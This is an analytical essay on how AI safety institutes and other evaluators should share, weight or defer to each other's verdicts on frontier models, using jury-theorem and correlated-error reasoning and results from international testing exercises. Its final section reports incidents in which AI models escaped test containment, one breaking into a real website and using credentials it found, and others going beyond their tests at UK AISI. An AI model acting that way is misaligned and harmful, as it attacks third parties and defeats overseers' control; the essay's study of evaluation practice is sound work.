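In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The aim was to improve testing methods rather than rank models, as Australia's Department of Industry explains in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

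*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results in full. In the work on fraud and leaks, two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The better one passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. A model could fail by doing something harmful, or by refusing or botching a harmless task.

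Drawing on lessons from the previous exercise, the institutes added a second AI judge and recorded the AI judges' scores on a separate sheet so that the scores would not influence the human judges. This protected some independence even in a project designed for sharing. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two AI judges disagreed with the humans on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, and were too lenient in most languages.

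In the hacking work, by contrast, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office first ran two open models with identical settings to check that their systems matched. Each team then changed different settings. One model did worse when the teams raised its temperature, which makes output more random, while the other's results barely changed. The models solved almost no extra tasks with double the token limit.

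Institutes also divided up the transcripts and read them. They found that the agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. If every team's system has the same fault, their scores can agree and still be too low, so someone has to read the transcripts.

Some members have continued the work in smaller groups. Singapore and South Korea followed up on the finding that agents mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their joint test of 12 routine tasks. But the network's exercises give only limited evidence about how well pooling would work when the stakes are high, because the institutes were mostly studying methods and no release depended on the results. They might share less freely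 if the logs contained instructions for making a weapon.

### The 2026 best-practice document

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, as UK AISI reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers existing tests that a computer can score.

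It recommends that evaluators who want to compare results always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They should also hold the prompt constant if they want to see whether it works better for one model than another. If they want to find out what a model is capable of, they should adapt the prompt to it, as the American institute did with SQuAD.

To keep evaluators from fooling themselves, the network also suggests that they refine their prompts on about 70–80% of the questions and report results only on the rest, so that a prompt can't raise the final score just by suiting the questions used to develop it. It suggests that they keep full logs and record the model version, the provider and every setting. If an AI model does the grading, the network suggests checking a sample of its grades against human judgments.

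The document doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two evaluators could follow it fully and still reach opposite verdicts. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, detailed guidance on agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person do a task, which are some of the most important kinds of evidence about a frontier model. UK AISI says the network will focus particularly on agents next.

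Members have published their own papers on some of the open questions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold details such as datasets on biological weapons and methods for breaking safeguards. This is sensible for publication, but overseers would need a private way to share such details to check each other's most important findings. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which results would change a decision. Good's theorem supports this advice, because evidence that can't change the decision adds no value.

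### Common methods and common blind spots

The main objection to this cooperation is that overseers who use the same methods also make the same mistakes. The institutes found the fault in the GSM8K results because their scores differed. If all three had used the same faulty parser and token limit, they might have got the same score, near 90%, and nobody would have looked for an error.

The network's advice could make this worse in one respect. The network advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to catch a broken set-up, but a result that matches the developer's will get less scrutiny than one that doesn't, so a mistake the evaluator shares with the developer is more likely to go unnoticed.

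Shared tools also tend to come from a few institutes. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agents exercise, but the records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three.

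In the agents exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member of the network, and Kenya, where people were best placed to notice a bad judgment in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues say the records can't show that this division of work caused the errors.

Supporters of pooling can reply that overseers can keep differences on purpose and write them down. The hacking teams did this by starting from identical settings and then changing different ones. In the work on fraud and leaks, France tried another model and rewrote the AI judge's instructions. South Korea tested models of several sizes and found that larger ones were usually safer. In one family, however, the larger model did worse on fraud, possibly because the AI judge had graded some answers wrongly. When results diverge, the other overseers can check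 the documented differences rather than search for an undocumented one, which can take weeks.

This reply is convincing for settings and prompts, but less so for the choice of test. Planned variation covers only the differences that someone thought to include. The hacking teams all used the same two sets of tasks, and changing the temperature could not show whether those tasks resemble a real attack.

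The drawbacks of standardising therefore depend on what overseers standardise. Common rules for logs and records barely reduce diversity and make errors much easier to trace. A common grader makes scores comparable but gives everyone the same grading errors, so it needs regular checks by people who can overrule it. Using the same tests and prompts is riskier. If the three institutes had agreed in advance to give only basic instructions on SQuAD, none of them would have learned that the model could score 82.7%.

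## The case for relying on the strongest evaluator

Some overseers are much better at testing than others. A weak overseer can miss a danger and reassure an official who would otherwise have listened to a stronger one, or it can raise a false alarm and delay a safe model. Its evaluation also takes time from the developer and from whoever reads the report. The other overseers might therefore do better to adopt the strongest evaluator's verdict than to reach their own.

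Access to models is already concentrated. According to NIST, the American centre's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part. A nonprofit or a small foreign institute would struggle to match this.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI, its American counterpart. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found.

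Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, has argued for part of this approach. When it agreed to develop tests with the American institute, it said developers could choose to "test their models once and share results" with the international network. Otherwise, it argued, governments would have to build their own testing facilities, which would be expensive and slow and probably wouldn't keep up with demand. Scale had a commercial interest in making this argument. It also proposed sharing only test results, which would leave each institute free to draw its own conclusion, whereas under deference the other institutes would adopt the strongest evaluator's conclusion as well.

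A limited budget strengthens the case for concentration. Arrhenius and Markström describe a model in which each candidate for a committee has a known competence and a salary, and each wrong decision has a cost. The committee with the lowest total cost is typically much smaller than the pool of candidates. They also cite a theorem that a panel of unequal judges is more accurate than a panel of equal ones with the same average competence. For example, three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 78.4% of the time. If the judges are instead right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. If the two weaker judges deferred to the strongest, the panel would be right 90% of the time.

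### The best weight for each vote

Majority rule gives every overseer's vote the same weight, and deference gives all the weight to one. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same rule. It applies to independent judges who face a yes-or-no question with two answers that are equally likely at the start. The group is most likely to be right if it adds up the weights on each side and follows the heavier side, where a judge with competence p has the weight:

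weight = log( p / (1 − p) )

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that the judge is right. A judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Competence | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

A judge who does no better than a coin toss gets no weight. Weights rise steeply as competence approaches 1, so a judge with a competence of 0.99 outweighs five judges at 0.7 combined. Each judge's weight depends only on that judge's own competence, not on how many other judges there are or how good they are.

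To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose three independent overseers have competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The strongest judges a model safe, and the other two judge it unsafe. If the model is safe, the probability of this split is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The split is more likely if the model is safe, so the strongest overseer is probably right even though the other two outvote it. This comparison multiplies the overseers' odds of being right, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The two weaker overseers have a combined weight of 1.69, less than the strongest overseer's 2.20.

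The weaker two evaluators together carry less weight than the strongest, so the best rule is to ignore them. The strongest is right 90% of the time. Under majority rule, the other two would overturn a correct verdict in 8.1% of cases and fix a wrong one in only 4.9%, reducing the group's accuracy to 86.8%. Deference is therefore a special case of weighting, in which one evaluator's weight exceeds the others' combined weight.

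Now suppose that four overseers with a competence of 0.7 work alongside the one at 0.9. If all four oppose the strongest, their combined weight of 3.39 exceeds its weight, so their verdict should prevail. If only three oppose it, the fourth sides with the strongest, and together they outweigh the other three by 3.04 to 2.54. The best rule is therefore to follow the strongest overseer unless all four others disagree. This rule gives the right verdict 91.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the strongest alone and 89.0% for a simple majority.

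Even with the best weights, the four extra overseers improve accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. If each needs its own laboratory, security clearances and two weeks with every model, a government could reasonably decide to spend the money on improving the strongest overseer instead.

### How often deference is the best rule

Small changes in competence can change the best rule. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, three judges have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, and the best one should decide alone. If the weakest improves from 0.55 to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule and is right 71.9% of the time, compared with 70% for the best judge.

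In another of their examples, two judges are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. The best rule is to follow the two strong judges when they agree and let the other three break the tie when they don't. This rule is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 90% for one strong judge alone and 87.7% for a simple majority. Weak overseers can therefore be useful when strong ones disagree, even if their opinions should otherwise be ignored.

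*Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) reports a simulation by Nitzan and Paroush of how often each decision rule is best. If each judge's competence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, deferring to the best judge is the best rule for 67.5% of panels of three, but only 19.9% of panels of five. Simple majority is the best rule for 32.5% of panels of three and 2.2% of panels of five. For most panels of five, the best rule is between these two. For example, following the best judge unless all the others disagree is the best rule for 10.7% of panels of five.

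These figures support deferring to the strongest overseer when there are few overseers, but they give equal weight to clearing an unsafe model and rejecting a safe one. In the example with competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, suppose again that the strongest overseer clears a model and the other two object. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, the chance that this model is unsafe is 0.049 / (0.081 + 0.049), or about 38%. Clearing it is more likely to be correct than rejecting it, but few officials would accept a 38% chance of releasing a model that could help someone make a bioweapon.

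Suppose instead that four models in five are safe, and that releasing an unsafe one does ten times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The official should release a model only if the odds that it is safe are better than 10 to 1. If the strongest overseer clears the model and both others object, the odds are only about 6.6 to 1, so the official should hold it back. If just one of the others objects, the odds are 36 to 1, so the official should release it. If the strongest objects, the odds are too low whatever the others say. The best rule in this example requires approval from the strongest overseer and at least one other. The weaker overseers therefore matter here, though they should have no influence if the only aim is to be right as often as possible.

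The simple formula also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models. The invented overseer from the first section clears 90% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones. Its clearance multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, while its objection multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 0.75/0.1 = 7.5. Its objections should therefore carry more weight than its clearances. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* derives a more general rule that uses the logarithms of such ratios. This rule also accepts inputs other than votes, such as each judge's confidence, so it better suits overseers who report measurements.

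### Knowing who is strongest

All these rules require someone to know how competent the overseers are. Berend and Sapir call this assumption "very restrictive and often far from being fulfilled". It is especially doubtful for overseers of AI models, because they rarely find out whether their judgments were right.

Suppose an official believes that one overseer has a competence of 0.9 and the other four have 0.7. The official is right about the four, but the supposed star is really at 0.75:

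| Rule | If the strongest is at 0.9 | If it is really at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest decides alone | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Only all four others together can overturn it | 91.7% | 80.4% |
| Simple majority | 89.0% | 85.0% |

Majority rule does 2.7 percentage points worse than the best rule if the official is right about the star, but deference does 10 points worse than majority rule if the official is wrong. Someone who isn't sure how good the strongest evaluator is should therefore lean towards more equal weights.

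A good track record would help, but it would have to be long. If someone could check 40 of an overseer's verdicts and found 36 correct, its true competence could still plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. In the example where the two other overseers each have a competence of 70%, the strongest should decide alone only if its competence is above about 84.5%, which is well inside that range.

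An evaluator's budget is a poor substitute for its track record when judging its competence. Transformer reports that the American centre, despite its small budget, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions. The credits in developers' documents are better evidence than budgets because they refer to actual findings. But developers decide what to include, and some of the American centre's findings may be classified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any proxy for competence can mislead, so excluding the people who score badly on it may make the group less accurate.

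Competence also differs by field. Suppose one overseer answers 90% of hacking questions and 60% of biology questions correctly, while another answers 60% of hacking questions and 85% of biology questions correctly. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the first has the higher average, but deferring to it on everything would give the right answer only 75% of the time. Deferring to the better overseer in each field would raise this to 87.5%. An official might therefore follow SecureBio on biology and the British institute on hacking, though someone would still have to combine their findings.

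An official could also ask the experts to rate each other. Shapley and Grofman suggest this for cases where nobody has a record of past success, and describe a procedure that combines the ratings into one estimate of each person's relative competence. Members of the international network have read each other's code and logs, so they probably know a good deal about which teams are careful. However, such ratings measure perceived competence, so a team using a method that everyone wrongly trusts would be rated highly. The official could also set weights by giving evaluators test questions with known answers, though good test questions about frontier models are hard to write.

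### Estimating competence from agreement

We can sometimes estimate how accurate judges are without knowing the right answers. If several judges make independent mistakes, the more accurate ones will agree with the others more often, because two judges agree whenever both are right.

In the simplest case, each judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models. Two judges with competences p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong:

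agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1) × (2q − 1). If we write d for 2p − 1, which measures how much better a judge is than a coin toss, then 2 × agreement − 1 is the product of the two judges' values of d. Three judges A, B and C form three pairs, which give three such products, and that is enough to find all three values:

d(A)² = [ d(A) × d(B) ] × [ d(A) × d(C) ] / [ d(B) × d(C) ]

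Suppose an official sees that A agrees with B on 66% of models and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 58%. The three products are 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16. So d(A)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, d(A) = 0.8, and A's competence is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 for B and for C, so the official can identify A as the strongest evaluator without knowing which models were safe.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean the judges have competences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The pattern of agreement can't rule this out, so the official has to assume the judges are usually right.

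Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, gives a fuller version that lets each judge's accuracy differ between the two kinds of case. He tested it on simple AI programs that used American census records to guess whether people had jobs. He trained them on separate data and separate facts about each person so that their mistakes would be nearly independent. In one test with 20,000 records, three programs all gave one of the two labels to 568 people. That label was right for 424 of them. The method estimated 399, while a majority vote would have treated all 568 as correct.

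The method can fail badly when errors are correlated. Suppose B and C are still right only 70% of the time, but they rely on the same test and always reach the same verdict. A still agrees with each of them on 66% of models. The products are now 0.32, 0.32 and 1, so d(A)² = 0.1024 and A's estimated competence falls from 0.9 to 0.66. The estimate for B and C rises to 1. An official who trusted the calculation would defer to B and C, which share a flawed test, and ignore A, the most accurate of the three.

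Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the method can sometimes detect broken assumptions. A judge's true score on a finite test is always a fraction, such as 17 out of 20, so an answer containing an irrational square root shows that the errors weren't independent. But he acknowledges that this check misses some correlated judges. It would miss B and C, because 0.66 and 1 are both possible scores. It would also probably raise too many false alarms in small samples, where even independent judges make a few of the same mistakes by chance.

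The method needs far more cases than overseers have. If B and C agree on 58% of models in the long run, they still have about a one in five chance of agreeing on no more than half of a sample of 40. The calculation then fails because it requires dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative number. The method is more promising for grading transcripts, where three teams could each mark thousands of a model's answers as harmful or harmless.

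Shapley and Grofman suggest a partial remedy when officials know which judges are likely to make the same mistakes. Officials can group those judges into a bloc, find the best decision rule within it, and treat the bloc as a single judge with its own competence and weight. B and C would then count as one judge at 0.7 instead of two at 1. To group judges this way, officials need to know where each judge's evidence came from.

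### The risks of depending on one overseer

If every overseer adopts the same verdict, nobody can catch a mistake in it. The strongest evaluator's tests could easily have a fault like the one in Singapore's mathematics test, which was found only because two other institutes had run the test themselves. Weaker institutes may also know things that stronger ones don't, as Canada's did about the copyright on *The Waste Land*.

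The American centre shows how quickly an overseer's position can change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the White House pushed out the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. The Associated Press says his replacement resigned within months. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre.

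None of this shows that the centre's tests were wrong. Some people told the AP that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, while critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. But any overseer that had relied on the centre's public reports would have had no new findings to adopt after June. A bill that Transformer describes would make the centre more secure by writing its role into law. That would offer some protection against political interference, but not against honest mistakes.

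Deference could also weaken the other overseers over time. An institute that will adopt someone else's verdict gives developers little reason to share their models and skilled testers little reason to stay. If the strongest evaluator later got worse, the others might no longer be good enough to notice. Rebuilding their teams and winning back developers' trust would take time.

The four overseers at 0.7 may therefore be worth more than the 1.7 points they add while the strongest is at 0.9. If the strongest slipped to 0.7, a majority of the five would be right 83.7% of the time. If the other four had closed or lost their skills by then, the official would be left with one overseer that was right 70% of the time. The four would not all need to test every model to stay in practice. Each could test a few models a year in full, including some that the strongest evaluator has also tested, so that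 officials could compare the results.

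## How much another overseer adds when all see the same evidence

In most of the calculations so far, each overseer had its own evidence. In practice, several overseers might read the same developer documents, run the same public benchmark or hire the same contractor. This is the first point on which the three views disagree. Supporters of separate judgments expect each new overseer to contribute something the others lack. If a new overseer only reviews the same evidence as the others, an official might do better to pay for a new test or let one strong evaluator review the evidence.

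### A ceiling set by the evidence

Condorcet's theorem assumes that each juror has a private clue about the defendant. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, point out that real jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, the hair is as likely to mislead the twelfth juror as the first.

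In the model, the truth first produces a body of evidence, which is occasionally misleading. Each juror then reads that evidence and may misread it. An ideal reader always draws the best conclusion from the evidence but is still wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. Each juror agrees with the ideal reader more than half the time, and the jurors misread independently of each other.

Suppose the evidence about an AI model points to the right verdict 90% of the time, and each overseer reads it correctly 80% of the time. An overseer is right when it reads good evidence correctly (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or misreads misleading evidence (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so its competence is 74%.

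For a panel, let q be the probability that the evidence points the right way, and M the probability that a majority reads it correctly, which comes from Condorcet's formula. Then:

P(majority is right) = q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

With three overseers, M is 0.896, so the majority is right with probability 0.9 × 0.896 + 0.1 × 0.104 = 0.817. The table compares such panels with panels of overseers who are also right 74% of the time but have independent evidence:

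| Number of overseers | Same evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 81.7% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| 7 | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| 11 | 89.1% | 95.9% |
| No limit | 90% | 100% |

As the panel grows, its majority verdict becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader's. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches 90%, the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding overseers cannot raise it above that.

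For a panel of three, though, the difference between the columns is only 1.5 percentage points. Extra overseers are worth having as long as misreading is a common source of error. If each overseer read the evidence correctly 95% of the time, one would be right 86% of the time and three would be right 89.4% of the time, so a fourth could add almost nothing. Improving the evidence can also help more than adding overseers. Going from five overseers to seven in the table adds 1.9 points, while improving the evidence from 90% to 95% reliable would add 4.4 points with the same five.

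The ceiling matters more to an official who needs to be very confident. In the published version of their paper, *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) add that even an enormous jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose that safe and unsafe models are equally common, and that seven overseers all clear a model. If they have independent evidence, the odds that the model is safe are about 1,500 to 1. If they have all read the same evidence, the odds are about 9 to 1. Further clearances can't raise the odds above that, so an official who needs odds of 10 to 1 can't get them from this evidence.

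Real overseers fall somewhere between the two columns, because they run some tests of their own and also read the same documents from the developer.

Sharing evidence can make a panel of overseers more accurate even though it makes their errors more correlated. Suppose that three overseers each run an independent test that points the right way 90% of the time, and each reads its own test correctly 80% of the time. If they work separately, their majority verdict is right 83.2% of the time. If they pool the three tests, an ideal reader would follow the majority of the tests and be right 97.2% of the time. If each overseer still reads the combined evidence correctly 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 87.4% of the time. The gain would shrink if the combined evidence were harder to read.

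### Other things overseers have in common

Shared evidence can lead several judges into the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions, such as heat or noise, that impair everyone's judgment. A secret ballot stops one juror's vote from influencing another's, but it doesn't remove these common causes.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, generalise the earlier result to all such common causes. They call a problem easy if the circumstances tend to lead judges to the right answer, and hard if the circumstances tend to mislead them. For example, a team of doctors would face a hard problem if they all relied on a pregnancy test that gave a rare false negative. In the simplest version of their model, every judge has the same probability p, above one half, of being right on any easy problem, and 1 −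 p on any hard one. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, rising if most problems are easy and falling if most are hard.

One argument for assuming that most problems are easy is that a judge who was usually wrong would notice and start reversing every opinion. This is reasonable for a weather forecaster but less convincing for overseers of AI models, who rarely learn whether they were right.

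Dietrich and Spiekermann also warn that the result is fragile. If judges are much further above chance on easy problems than they are below it on hard ones, adding judges can make the majority less accurate, even though most problems are easy. Suppose each overseer is right 99% of the time on four models in five, and 40% of the time on the fifth. One overseer alone is right 87.2% of the time, a majority of three 87.0%, a majority of eleven 84.9%, and a majority of a very large panel only 80%. Adding overseers improves accuracy very little on the easy models, and on the hard ones it makes the panel more likely to outvote the members who are right.

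The same reasoning explains why Condorcet's two conditions are so hard to satisfy together. To treat the judges as independent, we have to hold fixed everything they have in common, including the evidence. But if the evidence we hold fixed is misleading, the judges are no longer right more than half the time.

### The effective number of votes

We can convert the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. Let k be the number of judges, and score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Let v be the variance of one judge's score, and r the average correlation between two judges' scores. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same models.

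The variance of the total score is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each of which equals r × v:

variance of the total = k × v + k(k − 1) × r × v

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average score:

variance of the average = v × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

If n judges were independent, the variance of their average would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

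n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

As k grows, n approaches 1/r. These are some of the values:

| Correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | No ceiling |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Three judges with a correlation of 0.2 are worth exactly as much as nine with a correlation of 0.4. A government with three overseers might therefore gain more from making their methods less alike than from adding six more.

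In the example where overseers read the same evidence, the correlation between two of them is about 0.17, so adding more overseers can never provide the equivalent of more than about six independent votes. This fits the earlier table, where five independent overseers were right 88.6% of the time and seven were right 92.0%, on either side of the 90% ceiling for overseers who share evidence.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes, as a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong shows. In the model, each judge copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise ignores the leader. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the judges, the correlation between two judges' votes is the square of that probability. This is because their votes are linked only when both copy the leader. If each copies half the time,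 both do so a quarter of the time, and the correlation is 0.25.

Suppose judges with a competence of 74% each copy such a leader 41% of the time. The correlation between their judgments is about 0.17, the same as when they read the same evidence. When the leader is wrong, a judge is right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which happens about 44% of the time (0.59 × 0.74). Because that is below one half, a very large panel would repeat every mistake the leader makes and be right only 74% of the time, compared with a ceiling of 90% with shared evidence.

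If the judges instead copied the leader less than about 32% of the time, each would still be right more than half the time when the leader was wrong, and a large panel would be almost certain to reach the right answer. Karge credits Goodin and Spiekermann with finding this kind of threshold. Krishna Ladha similarly put a limit on the average correlation between pairs of voters, and Dietrich and List note that models of correlated votes usually keep Condorcet's conclusion as long as the correlation is low enough. When judges share evidence, however, even a small chance that it is misleading limits how accurate the panel can be, however many judges it has.

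An official should therefore ask why two overseers' judgments are correlated, as well as how strongly. Asking one overseer to reach its conclusion first might solve the problem if it often copies the other, but won't help if both read the same flawed report.

### Nine language models, two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number of votes for a panel of nine language models from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

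The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Nine models therefore provided only 2.18 effective votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those.

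Kohli found that the difficulty of the pairs, measured by how much the human labellers had disagreed, accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall from 94%. Even on pairs where at least 80% of the labellers agreed, the nine models gave only 2.67 effective votes. On the more ambiguous pairs, some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most labellers did not choose.

Using models from different suppliers helped little. Models from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Two standard methods of combining the votes, one of which weighted each model by its known accuracy, also helped little, closing at most 11% of the gap on any of the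 four datasets Kohli tried.

Kohli also estimated that panels of ten human labellers would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison is biased in the humans' favour because other people from the same pool decided what counted as correct.

Kohli studied language models labelling text, so 0.391 is not an estimate of the correlation between overseers of frontier AI models. Institutions that investigate a model for months have staff who can notice an odd result and change the test, which a model answering a fixed question can't do. The study is more directly relevant to the AI judges that the international network's institutes used to grade answers. Two institutes could easily make the same mistakes in grading transcripts even if they used models from different companies.

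### When agreement is a warning

Independent judges who are less than perfect should disagree fairly often, so a split panel is no sign that the panel has failed. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*).

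Too little disagreement is more suspicious. Seven independent overseers who were each right 74% of the time would be unanimous about only 12% of models. If they all read the same evidence, as in the first example, they would be unanimous about 21%. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of dependence after allowing for easy questions and judges of unequal competence. These allowances would be difficult to make for AI overseers. If seven institutes all cleared a weak model, they would probably have agreed because a weak model is easy to judge safe.

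A unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. Sasahara and colleagues cite work by Gunn and colleagues on a "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement becomes less reassuring once we allow for a systematic failure. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose again that each overseer clears 90% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a tool they all use is broken in a way that makes every model look safe. The table shows how much a unanimous clearance multiplies the odds that a model is safe:

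| Overseers, all clearing the model | If the tool can't fail | If it has a 1% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 47 | 29 |
| 5 | 605 | 54 |
| 10 | about 366,000 | 36 |
| 20 | about 134 billion | 13 |

If the tool might be faulty, the absence of alarms is most reassuring with five overseers and becomes less so as more are added. With a working tool, at least one of ten overseers would raise a false alarm about a safe model 65% of the time, so the absence of any alarm starts to suggest that the tool is broken.

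In this example, nine clearances and one objection would be much better evidence of safety than ten clearances. They would multiply the odds of safety by about 13,500 instead of 36, because the objection shows that the tool can still raise an alarm. This holds only if all ten overseers used the same tool. If the objector used its own tool, the other nine might all have missed something. In either case, an official would want to know what the objection was about.

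Running the tool on a model that everyone knows to be dangerous is an easier way to rule out the fault. If the tool flags that model, a later unanimous clearance is much stronger evidence of safety. Officials may not think to ask for this test. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

### What overseers share

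AI overseers' errors may be correlated for several reasons, including shared benchmarks and shared software. The teams in the international network's hacking exercise all used the same tasks, and the American and British institutes used some of the same software when they tested models together.

The developer is also a source, because it chooses which version of the model to send to testers and writes the documents they use to decide where to look. If the developer has overlooked an ability and every tester starts from its documents, they are all more likely to overlook it. An overseer can write its own benchmark or code, but it depends on the developer for a version of an unreleased model.

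Contractors are a less visible source. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fault that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for developers, discovered in one of its test environments in July 2026. The tests asked models to find hidden information by breaking into simulated systems. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In one test the invented name of the target matched a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. The model also found and used credentials for the site.

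Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and began an audit. It also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. So one contractor's mistake had affected tests for several companies.

This shows that evaluations for rival developers can share a point of failure. The fault was in containment, and OpenAI's account mentions no incorrect scores, so the incident isn't evidence that any overseer reached a wrong verdict. But a similar fault could make a model look more capable if it found help online, or less capable if it wasted its attempts on the wrong target.

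The correlation in the formula measures whether several overseers make the same mistake about one model, but here one tester had the same problem with several companies' models. The problem would cause correlated errors between overseers if, say, a government institute and an auditor both relied on Irregular's results for the same model. They might not realise they shared a source unless each named its contractors.

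OpenAI described a similar incident at UK AISI in the same post. The institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but hadn't clearly told them how they were allowed to use it. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two testers had similar problems within days of each other, but the immediate causes were different, so similar failures don't necessarily mean that testers share a tool. OpenAI said that in both incidents, increasingly capable models had exposed weaknesses in how testers set up and controlled their tests.

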